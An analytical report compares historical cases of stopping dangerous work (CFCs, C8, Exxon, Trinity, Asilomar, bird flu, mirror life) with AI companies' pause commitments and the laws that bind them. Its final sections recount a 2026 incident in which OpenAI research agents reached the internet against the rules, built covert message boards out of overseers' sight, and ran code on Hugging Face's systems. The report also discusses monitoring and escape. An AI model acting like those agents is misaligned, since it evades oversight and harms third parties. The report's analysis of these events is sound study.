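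A DuPont official told Congress that nobody had discussed money that week. This may be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the company had made the commercial decision in 1986. Ordinary CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s, while DuPont expected to sell the substitutes for five to ten times as much and at higher margins, because few companies could make them.

The chemical company could not earn those margins unless governments restricted CFCs. Suppose a refrigerator needs one pound of coolant, and a pound of CFCs costs $1 while a pound of the substitute costs $7 (these prices are invented). A company that offers only the substitute will lose its customers to a rival that still sells CFCs. If the law forbids CFCs everywhere, each refrigerator costs $6 more, which hardly affects sales, and the chemical company makes more profit than before.

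*Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith, 1998) helps to rule out two other explanations for DuPont's change in strategy. New leaders with different values cannot account for it, because senior management was consistent throughout the change. Expiring patents cannot account for it either, because the CFC patents had run out in the 1940s.

After DuPont had committed itself to phasing out CFCs, its executives urged the EPA in 1991 to bring the deadline forward. But it also fought restrictions on HCFCs, substitutes that still damaged ozone, though less than CFCs did. DuPont kept its 1975 promise in the sense that it acted within days of strong new evidence. By then, a treaty bound its rivals and it had a more profitable product to sell.

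### DuPont and C8

During the same decade DuPont faced a similar choice over C8, also called PFOA, a chemical it used to make the non-stick coating Teflon. By the early 1960s its chief toxicologist had found that C8 enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s the company knew that C8 built up in human blood and did not break down. In 1981 it monitored the babies of seven women who had worked with C8, and two were born with eye or nostril defects. DuPont moved its female workers away from C8 but did not tell the authorities or the people living near its West Virginia plant.

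In 1984 DuPont employees quietly collected tap water from around the plant and found C8 in it. The heads of nine business units met that May to decide whether to stop using C8, keep using it but reduce the pollution, or carry on as before. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but they chose to carry on, and DuPont more than doubled production.

*Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses company documents disclosed in lawsuits to work out whether this choice was profitable. It converts every sum to its 1984 value, since a payment due decades later costs a company much less today. DuPont's managers thought giving up C8 would endanger profits of $100–200 million a year, worth about $1.1 billion in total. An incinerator to destroy the waste would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or $18.8 million in total.

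DuPont eventually paid about $1.1 billion in settlements, fines and health studies, mostly in 2005 and 2017. Because the bill came so late, it was worth only about $100 million in 1984. The incinerator was therefore a good investment for shareholders only if

p × $100 million > $18.8 million

where p is the chance of being caught and punished. The break-even chance is about 19 per cent.

Shapira and Zingales also estimate the harm to the 70,000 people in the nearest water districts at $369 million, counting only six diseases and leaving out damage to the environment. Their figures give these values for the three options, assuming that the incinerator would have prevented all the harm and all the penalties:

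| Choice in 1984 | Value to DuPont with a 10% chance of punishment | Value to DuPont if punishment is certain | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop using C8 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Continue with an incinerator | $1,081 million | $1,081 million | $1,081 million |
| Continue without one | $1,090 million | $1,000 million | $731 million |

The 19 per cent figure applies to reducing the pollution, not to giving up C8. Even certain punishment would have cost DuPont less than a tenth of the profits it would have lost by giving up C8, so the threat of a lawsuit could never have made it stop. Delay protected DuPont's shareholders more than limited liability did, because the company was rich enough to pay.

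Shapira and Zingales think DuPont's managers must have put the chance of punishment below 19 per cent, because the company was caught only through a series of unlikely events. For example, the farmers who first sued found an expert lawyer through a family connection, and executives had written frankly in emails that they did not expect a court to see. If four such events each had a 50 per cent chance, all four would happen only 6 per cent of the time. I don't think this calculation settles the matter, because it gives the chance of being caught in one way, and DuPont could have been caught in others. Their evidence of weak enforcement is more convincing. When the EPA offered companies an amnesty in 1991, it received 11,000 late reports of chemical risks, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years.

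It is also unclear how well the executives understood the danger. The memo of the 1984 meeting records a consensus that low exposure over a long period posed no health hazard. Shapira and Zingales say the memo left out important findings, but they accept that the documents do not prove a conscious decision to harm anyone. The documents do show that managers chose not to find out more. When company scientists asked for money in 1991 to study the effects of C8, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued".

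In the early 2000s 3M, which supplied DuPont with the chemical C8, told DuPont that it was phasing C8 out. DuPont began making its own. It stopped using C8 only in 2013, a year after an independent panel had linked the chemical to six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer.

The two DuPont cases overlap in time, so a difference in corporate character can't explain why the company gave up CFCs but kept using C8. In 1988, DuPont won praise for giving up CFCs and also learned that C8 caused cancer in animals. Scientists outside the company had measured the ozone loss, and governments were already acting on it, but hardly anyone outside DuPont and 3M knew that C8 was in the water.

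### Exxon and global warming

Exxon's scientists told its top managers in 1977 that burning fossil fuels would heat the planet. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes compared all 16 available projections that Exxon's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 with later temperatures. The projected warming averaged 0.20°C per decade, about the same as in projections by university and government scientists. Depending on how one counts, between 63 and 83 per cent of Exxon's projections were consistent with the temperatures that followed.

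The company's scientists also expected human-caused warming to become detectable around the year 2000, give or take five years. In 1995 an international panel of climate scientists announced that it had detected a human influence. Yet in 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough "to make reasonable predictions". In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, called climate models "not competent". A 1988 company memo had set out the strategy of emphasising uncertainty.

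This is strong evidence that Exxon did not continue out of ignorance. It is weaker evidence that the company kept the science secret, because its scientists published some of their projections in journals and often worked with academics. Governments could read much the same science and continued to permit and subsidise oil. Supran and Oreskes have given expert advice in lawsuits against Exxon, which denies misleading the public. However, anyone can check the temperature forecasts against the record.

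Exxon would have lost nearly everything by stopping, because oil and gas were its main business. No substitute in the 1980s could have replaced petrol at a similar price, and other producers would have supplied much of the oil that Exxon left in the ground. These were reasons not to close the company, but they don't explain why it disputed findings that its own scientists shared. Disputing them added to public doubt, which made it easier for governments to delay limits on the whole industry.

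### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

The scientists who built the first atomic bomb considered whether it might kill everyone. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the fusion heated the surrounding air to the same temperature, the reaction would spread around the world. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* describes how Teller took the idea to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion. According to the novelist Pearl Buck, the physicist Arthur Compton said that all work on the bomb should stop if there was even the slightest chance of such a disaster.

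The physicists could calculate whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Burning air gains energy from fusion and loses it mostly as radiation, so the fire can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. They found that the loss was larger, even under assumptions that made ignition much easier than anyone believed it was. According to Bethe, as reported in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, they had ruled out the danger before the first test in July 1945.

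The surviving argument left some doubt. Teller and two colleagues set it out in a 1946 report, concluding that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread but that the lack of experiments made further work "highly desirable". That year another physicist, Percy Bridgman, worried about a planned underwater test. He thought the case for taking even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider. In 1979 a fuller calculation showed that no bomb could ignite the Earth's air or oceans.

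Work on the bomb never stopped while the physicists checked the risk, so this case shows only that they took it seriously. A small group within a secret wartime project decided, on behalf of everyone alive, that the answer was good enough. Their great advantage was that they understood the relevant physics well. If their calculation had shown that the danger was real, Compton would have had a clear reason to demand a halt.

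### The genetic engineers' pause

Biologists did stop in 1974. They had just learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria, a method called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, one of its pioneers, had planned to insert genes from a monkey virus into a bacterium related to those in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg put the experiment off.

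In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, the ability to make toxins, or genes from animal viruses. Nobody had fallen ill, and the scientists said the danger was only potential. The signers included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the main technique and had more to gain than almost anyone from continuing.

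The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 around 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the risk. Riskier experiments needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and scientists would not yet do the most dangerous ones. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these precautions into rules for the researchers it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as scientists gained experience and the early fears came to seem too great.

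The commercial pressure came mostly afterwards. Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, two months before the NIH issued its rules. Those rules did not bind private companies, though most said they would follow them voluntarily. Industry and many scientists opposed bills in Congress that would have made the rules compulsory for everyone, and none passed. In 1978 Genentech and its academic partners produced human insulin in bacteria using genes they had built chemically, which avoided the strict controls on genes taken from human cells. The drug company Eli Lilly then needed tanks far larger than the ten litres the rules normally allowed, so it applied to the NIH for an exception and got it.

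Industry accepted the rules, but nobody had asked it to give up a product that was already earning money. The scientists who paused gave up a few months' work on selected experiments and could do other research in the meantime. Their careers depended on a few funders and journals that could have punished anyone who continued the paused experiments.

### Two pauses in bird-flu research

The bird-flu virus H5N1 has killed roughly half or more of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spreads between people. In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. They wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics feared that the virus might escape from a laboratory or that someone might copy the work to make a weapon.

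In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause. They extended it to about a year while governments reviewed their safety rules, then resumed the work. Unlike the biologists of 1974, they paused after completing the most controversial experiments, and journals published both studies in full during the pause. The researchers said from the start that the work was important and that they needed time to explain its benefits.

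The US government imposed its own pause in October 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled live anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox that summer. It stopped funding experiments that might make influenza or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS more dangerous, though the NIH soon exempted some projects. The pause lasted until December 2017, when a new review system replaced it. Officials approved further work by Fouchier and Kawaoka under that system.

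The government could enforce this pause on research it funded, but could only ask privately funded researchers to pause. The accidents had made the danger visible, although none of them involved the paused experiments. Neither pause ended this line of research, but they gave officials time to write rules. Critics and supporters still disagree about whether those rules are strict enough.

### Mirror life

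The most recent case, mirror bacteria, is the closest to a halt in advance. Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things use only one. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* explains that the human immune system might not detect it, so an infection could be deadly, and that it could spread unchecked through many plant and animal species.

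In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that nobody should make mirror bacteria unless strong new evidence showed that they would be safe. This reverses the burden of proof in DuPont's 1975 promise, which allowed production to continue until somebody had shown harm. Some of the 38 had themselves worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports that researchers around the world have since taken up the issue.

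Nobody had made a mirror organism by the end of 2026. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, Glickstein (2026) thinks that scientists might be able to make one in ten to 30 years. According to Science Focus, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing. Laboratories had already built some of the parts, including enzymes that can copy mirror genetic material.

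So far the restraint is voluntary. Several American funders have said they will not support work aimed at creating mirror life, and ECOticias reports that a UNESCO ethics committee has recommended a global moratorium. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, proposed an international code of conduct that might lead to stronger action by governments. The scientists who signed the 2024 warning believed no researcher was actively trying to make mirror bacteria. But Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) write in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell, and they expect that some scientists may pursue it despite the risk.

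Scientists agree less about which earlier steps towards a mirror cell should stop. Mirror-image proteins could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Chemists can make these proteins without a living mirror cell. Ting Zhu, a leading maker of mirror-image enzymes, asked in the journal Nature in 2025 whether research on such molecules should stop too. Scientists give up very little today by accepting a ban on the final organism alone. The ban would become harder to maintain if legitimate drug research supplied nearly all the parts, since one laboratory could then take the last step alone. Kalra and colleagues warn that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds.

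### What went with stopping

| Case | Evidence at the time | Who could stop | Cost of stopping | Alternative | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Disputed theory in 1974, measured ozone loss by 1988 | A few large producers and their governments | $600 million in yearly sales for DuPont | Costlier chemicals with better margins | DuPont backed limits in 1986 and a phase-out in 1988 |
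| C8 | Signs of harm to animals and workers, mostly secret | DuPont | $100–200 million in yearly profits | A cheap incinerator | DuPont doubled production and stopped in 2013 |
| Fossil fuels | Accurate forecasts from 1977 | Many companies and states | Most of Exxon's business | None at a similar price | Exxon carried on and disputed the science |
| Atomic bomb | A fear that physicists could test by calculation | Leaders of one secret project | Possible loss of a wartime weapon | None | Work continued during the check |
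| Recombinant DNA | No known harm | A small field and its funders | Months of delay | Other experiments | Seven-month pause, then rules |
| Bird flu | Spread between ferrets, later laboratory accidents | Two main groups, then the US government | Delayed research and grants | Safer flu research | Pauses of one and three years, then rules |
| Mirror life | Theory only | A few laboratories and their funders | Little so far | Mirror molecules without a living cell | Voluntary restraint, no organism yet |

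Better evidence did not reliably lead people to stop. The biologists of 1974 and the mirror-life scientists held back before anyone had been harmed, while Exxon carried on despite its excellent forecasts of global warming. Evidence had the most effect on a company when outsiders could see it. The public could understand a hole in the ozone layer, and DuPont's customers and regulators could act on the same measurements as DuPont. But DuPont's executives could hide the findings about C8 from outsiders by keeping them in numbered copies and shredding them afterwards.

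A cheap alternative also helped, but in the C8 case DuPont refused one that would have cost about 2 per cent of the profits at stake. It acted differently on CFCs because it expected regulation soon, whereas with C8 it expected a lawsuit decades later, if ever. Regulation also removed the fear that rivals would take the business. Having few decision-makers makes an agreement easier to reach, but it does not make them want to stop. DuPont needed nobody else's agreement to give up C8 when it refused the alternative.

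Most of the scientists paused their work and could resume it within months or a few years. CFCs are the only case here in which a company ended an established product line after a public warning about a global danger, and that company had a replacement in development. Exxon would have had to give up most of its income permanently. People seem far more willing to stop when they expect to start again or to sell something else.

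These advantages usually came together, so we can't tell from seven cases which mattered most. The cases also aren't a random sample. Historians know so much about C8 and Exxon because lawsuits and journalists made internal documents public, and a company that quietly drops a dangerous product seldom attracts either. Asilomar is famous partly because the scientists who took part were proud of it. In a random sample, the companies might have behaved better than these three, and the scientists worse.

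None of these cases combines a risk of human extinction with commercial rewards on the scale of AI. Exxon had large profits at stake, but the harm from its products built up slowly and was unlikely to kill everyone. The physicists of 1942 feared the end of the world while under pressure to win a war, but they found that the danger was not real. Mirror life may pose a real risk of extinction, and scientists have so far held back from making it, but nobody has yet offered them large sums of money to make it.

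## What have AI companies promised to do?

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve AI developers that have published a safety framework, a set of rules that require safeguards, and sometimes a pause, when a model reaches dangerous capabilities. The companies mostly judge the evidence of danger themselves, as DuPont did when it promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if they proved harmful. These promises are worth more if they cover research as well as release, and if someone outside the company can enforce them.

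### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

The most unusual promise came from OpenAI, whose 2018 charter said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI feared that the last stage of developing AGI would become a race with no time for precautions. The promise would typically take effect once the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

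A promise like this could remove the reason to race, but to keep it OpenAI would have had to admit that a competitor was ahead and careful enough. The charter did not specify who would judge this, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. Such agreements were always unlikely because the founders of OpenAI's main rivals distrusted it so much.

*Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause as one way OpenAI had given itself the right incentives. The company's new principles of April 2026 omit the promise, according to Euronews (2026). Altman had written that month that AGI "makes people do crazy things" and that the remedy was to share the technology so widely that nobody controlled it.

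### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards as models became more dangerous. Anthropic wrote that this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

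The pledge always had exceptions. In 2023 Anthropic allowed for looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From 2024 it could also lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Otherwise, Anthropic was supposed to stop regardless of what its rivals did.

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the pledge when it completely rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call this the policy's most significant update yet. The version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally".

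Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which means one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to AI doing the research. (If a normal year's progress is worth a ninefold increase in computing power, a doubled pace is worth an 81-fold increase.)

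- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It may resume earlier if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

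Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, the most dangerous case in the models of racing. The second promise also becomes weaker as the number of rivals grows. Suppose Anthropic has a 70 per cent chance of getting strong evidence that any one competitor is careful. With three competitors, and independent chances, it has a 34 per cent chance of getting that evidence about all of them. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but this does not oblige it to pause.

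In July, Anthropic clarified the trigger in a way that makes it harder to reach. The threshold based on pace does not apply if overall progress stays steady, even if AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would be without them. This could happen if other factors, such as a shortage of computing power, hold progress back. Anthropic argues that this threshold is meant to detect runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend may well continue. But the company could then depend on AI for much of its research without having to delay anything, as long as the AI could not yet replace its whole research staff.

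At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether the risks are acceptable. If they want to proceed largely because rivals' systems make the world dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. Anthropic must obtain an outside review when its public report on a highly capable model leaves out important information. The reviewers can publish their disagreement but cannot stop the work. About once a year, another outside organisation checks whether Anthropic has followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were safe.

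### Why Anthropic changed its mind

Anthropic's main reason for no longer binding itself to pause is that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In a statement reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

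This is the replacement argument again, and Anthropic gives no figures for it. In Li Gan's model, however, one company's withdrawal lowers the risk. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It withdrew the pledge before any pause had put it at a disadvantage, because it expected to face that choice.

Critics reply that the pledge was valuable because it was supposed to hold under pressure. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post explaining the change, accepts that people could easily think Anthropic had bound itself "to the mast", like Odysseus, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. One commenter answered that Anthropic employees had described the policy that way more than a dozen times, and had told the commenter to hold the company to it rather than to any vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward.

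The blogger Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. Zvi also asks why other companies should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

In Anthropic's defence, a company that no longer intends to keep a promise should withdraw it openly, so that governments and employees stop relying on it. The new policy also requires Anthropic to admit when its models pose a serious risk, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous, which could help a government decide whether to step in. But the policy no longer requires the company to stop, only to explain why it is continuing.

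### OpenAI's "Critical" level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

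A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. One test for the Critical level in self-improvement is whether AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months.

The promised "halt" is a pause, which OpenAI can end by writing the missing standard. OpenAI also judges for itself whether the safeguards are good enough. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet said how it would respond to Critical models. OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In September 2026, it designated Astra as its first Critical model because of its hacking ability.

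A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a deputy takes the final decision and can act without the group. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done so and conclude that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. The last condition allows a large drop in standards. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 99 per cent of dangerous requests and a rival's blocked 60 per cent, OpenAI could go down to 61 per cent and still meet it. Such a drop would be ruled out only if OpenAI itself judged that it would meaningfully increase the overall risk.

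In August 2026, as models approached or reached its Critical thresholds, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023 (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach because developing and testing models internally was becoming more dangerous.

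In September, OpenAI published part of that approach in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which recommends that no frontier reinforcement learning run continue without structured documentation of its safety. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the details. A colleague from another team writes a report looking for flaws in the safety argument, and then senior leaders review it. Any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

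These rules are stricter than the 2025 framework because staff must argue that a run is safe before it continues, and one executive with doubts can stop it. But all the reviewers work for OpenAI, and a veto offers less protection if the chief executive can replace the person who uses it. OpenAI called the rules initial guidelines and was still working on a framework to formalise them.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Seoul commitments

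Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. An internal body must approve a written safety case before the company releases a model widely, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its security measures will fully work only if the rest of the industry adopts them. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the latest changes but criticises the company for relying on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

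Meta promised in its February 2025 framework to stop developing any model that uniquely enabled a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack, if the company could not reduce the danger. The framework did not cover models that escaped their makers' control. xAI addressed that risk in August 2025, but its test was undemanding. A model would pass if it gave dishonest answers less than half the time when a questioner pressed it to lie.

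Many of these frameworks followed a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies, including all five discussed here, made the same voluntary commitments. Each agreed to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risk below that level. This is the broadest promise to stop that the industry has made, but each company sets its own limit and no one can penalise a company that ignores it.

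| Promise | Trigger | Degree of stopping | Who decides | Who checks | Ways out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI charter, 2018 | A careful rival close to AGI | Halting competing work | Not specified | Nobody named | OpenAI decides that no rival qualifies |
| Anthropic policy, 2023 | Safeguards fall behind capabilities | Pausing | Anthropic's leaders | Board and trust | Adequate safeguards, or an extreme emergency |
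| Anthropic policy, July 2026 | A highly capable model, plus a clear lead or careful rivals | Pausing | Chief executive and scaling officer | Board, trust and sometimes outside reviewers | A strong safety argument, a lost lead or a careless rival |
| OpenAI framework, 2025 | Critical capability | Pausing | Chief executive | Board committee | New safeguards, or a less careful rival |
| Google DeepMind framework, 2026 | A critical capability level | Withholding | Internal body | Little outside checking | An approved safety case |
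| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Intolerable risk that safeguards cannot reduce | Withholding or halting | Each company | Mainly public reporting | Each company sets its own limit |
| Meta framework, 2025 | A model that uniquely enables a catastrophic attack | Pausing | Senior managers | No outside approval | Safeguards that reduce the risk |
| xAI framework, 2025 | Failed tests or an imminent threat | Withholding, perhaps a temporary shutdown | xAI staff | No outside approval | xAI decides that the risk is acceptable |

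### Is a conditional promise worth having?

A promise to match a rival's safeguards can help two careful companies stay careful, since neither gains much by cutting its safeguards if the other will do the same. A company is also more likely to keep a promise that does not require it to give up its position to a more reckless competitor.

The same promise achieves nothing if both companies start out careless, because each can keep its word while waiting for the other to improve. A company could instead promise to stop as soon as certain named rivals signed the same text. Then none of them would have to stop before the others, and anyone could see who had refused to sign. None of the promises in the table takes this form.

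Companies have also tended to rewrite their rules when the rules were about to apply. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed a security standard to exclude some threats from insiders, about a week before it first applied that standard to a model. OpenAI began its latest rewrite when Astra was approaching the Critical level. The timing could be innocent, since a company learns most about a dangerous capability when its models are close to having it. But that is also when a company has the most to lose by stopping, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it changed the rules because of what it learned or because it didn't want to stop.

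### What the law adds

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. California and the European Union now regulate frontier developers, but their rules leave most of that decision to the companies.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use only internally. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and may not punish employees who report safety concerns. The law does not specify when a company must stop. A company can remove a promise to pause from its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

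The maximum penalty is $1 million for each violation. That is less than 0.001 per cent of the $117 billion that Anthropic expected to keep from its share sales, so the fine alone would hardly discourage a company from breaking a promise to pause. A public finding that the company had broken the law might hurt it more.

SB 53 can also discourage companies from making strong promises, because anything a company puts in its legal framework becomes enforceable. Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI (2026) also published a Frontier Governance Framework for the Californian and European rules, and said its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. TensorFeed describes OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework as "the subset that the law can actually hold it to". A company might therefore break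 its best-known promise without breaking the law.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring a stop. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. But they set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

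Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act, the law behind the code, which requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order a company to restrict a model's availability in the EU or withdraw it from the market, and to fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The power to keep a model off the EU market gives much less protection against a dangerous model that a company trains and uses only in its own laboratory in California.

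## What have AI companies done when they saw a serious danger?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both suspended some training and withheld some models or abilities from the public because they saw a danger. Neither has announced a halt to any line of research. The best-documented case is OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

### OpenAI's pause, step by step

OpenAI described its response in four posts between 7 August and 1 September, which together give this sequence:

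- 19 to 21 July: A security alert led staff to the agents' activity. OpenAI began stopping the hacking tests that day, connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed its involvement on 21 July.
- Late July: OpenAI suspended research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It quarantined the research model behind most of the attack, and staff checked the suspended work piece by piece before letting any of it resume.
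- 7 August: In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack. It paused all work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.
- 18 August: OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models meant for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.
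- 28 August: OpenAI restarted the large run.
- 1 September: OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

OpenAI released Astra soon afterwards.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that much of the company's work continued during the pause, including smaller training runs, tests, other research and work on customer products. OpenAI also kept working on Astra wherever the new security rules were already in place, and it announced no pause in pretraining.

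OpenAI wrote that the repairs had brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research, but it put no figure on either. *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, a Chinese news report by 杨, says executives had not estimated how much delay the new procedures would cause. OpenAI gave a figure only for monitoring, in which automated systems check a model's reasoning and actions. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it covers, and that OpenAI will not bill customers for it.

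If the number of chips is fixed, the monitored activity has to shrink by a sixth, because work that used to need 100 chips now needs 120. Over a year, that amounts to losing two months of the monitored work. The monitoring may therefore slow OpenAI down more than the two-week pause did.

The large run was on hold for at most 40 days, counting from the first alert. For comparison, the common rule in Li Gan's model would add 51 months to the race.

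### What allowed the work to resume

OpenAI restarted the large run once its new safety and security requirements were in place. Before releasing Astra, it also wanted evidence that criminals could not easily use the model for hacking and that the model would not attack other systems by itself.

In tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try more than once. If each request had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made five would have a 36 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore added other filters, set tighter limits for accounts it considered risky, and at first gave only selected testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. It accepted that these safeguards would also hinder legitimate security work.

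The evidence about Astra's own behaviour came mainly from the tests in which it ignored forbidden targets and never tried to get around an automatic reviewer. But the run that restarted on 28 August was for later versions of Astra, and those results don't show how a later version will behave after more training.

OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model may never have formally applied. OpenAI paused only part of the work on Astra, and at that point it had said only that it could not rule out the Critical level. By the time it confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached that level, it had already judged the safeguards sufficient.

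### The warnings before the pause

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in 2024 that catching an AI trying to escape might not persuade its developer to stop using it. OpenAI suspended work within days of tracing the attack, which seems to count against his argument, but its staff had caught the agents misbehaving weeks earlier.

In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the unauthorised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server that hosted the board. Security staff blocked one of the agents' routes, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the server, which also erased the board. OpenAI then resumed the hacking tests. By 8 July the agents had built a new board, and on 11 July they were running their own code on Hugging Face's computers.

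OpenAI says the leaders handling the crash did not know about the board or understand how much the agents were communicating. This differs from Shlegeris's case, in which the developer knows what the AI has done and continues anyway. OpenAI had monitoring tools but was not using them on these tests. In their current form, the tools would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. 杨 reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated the system.

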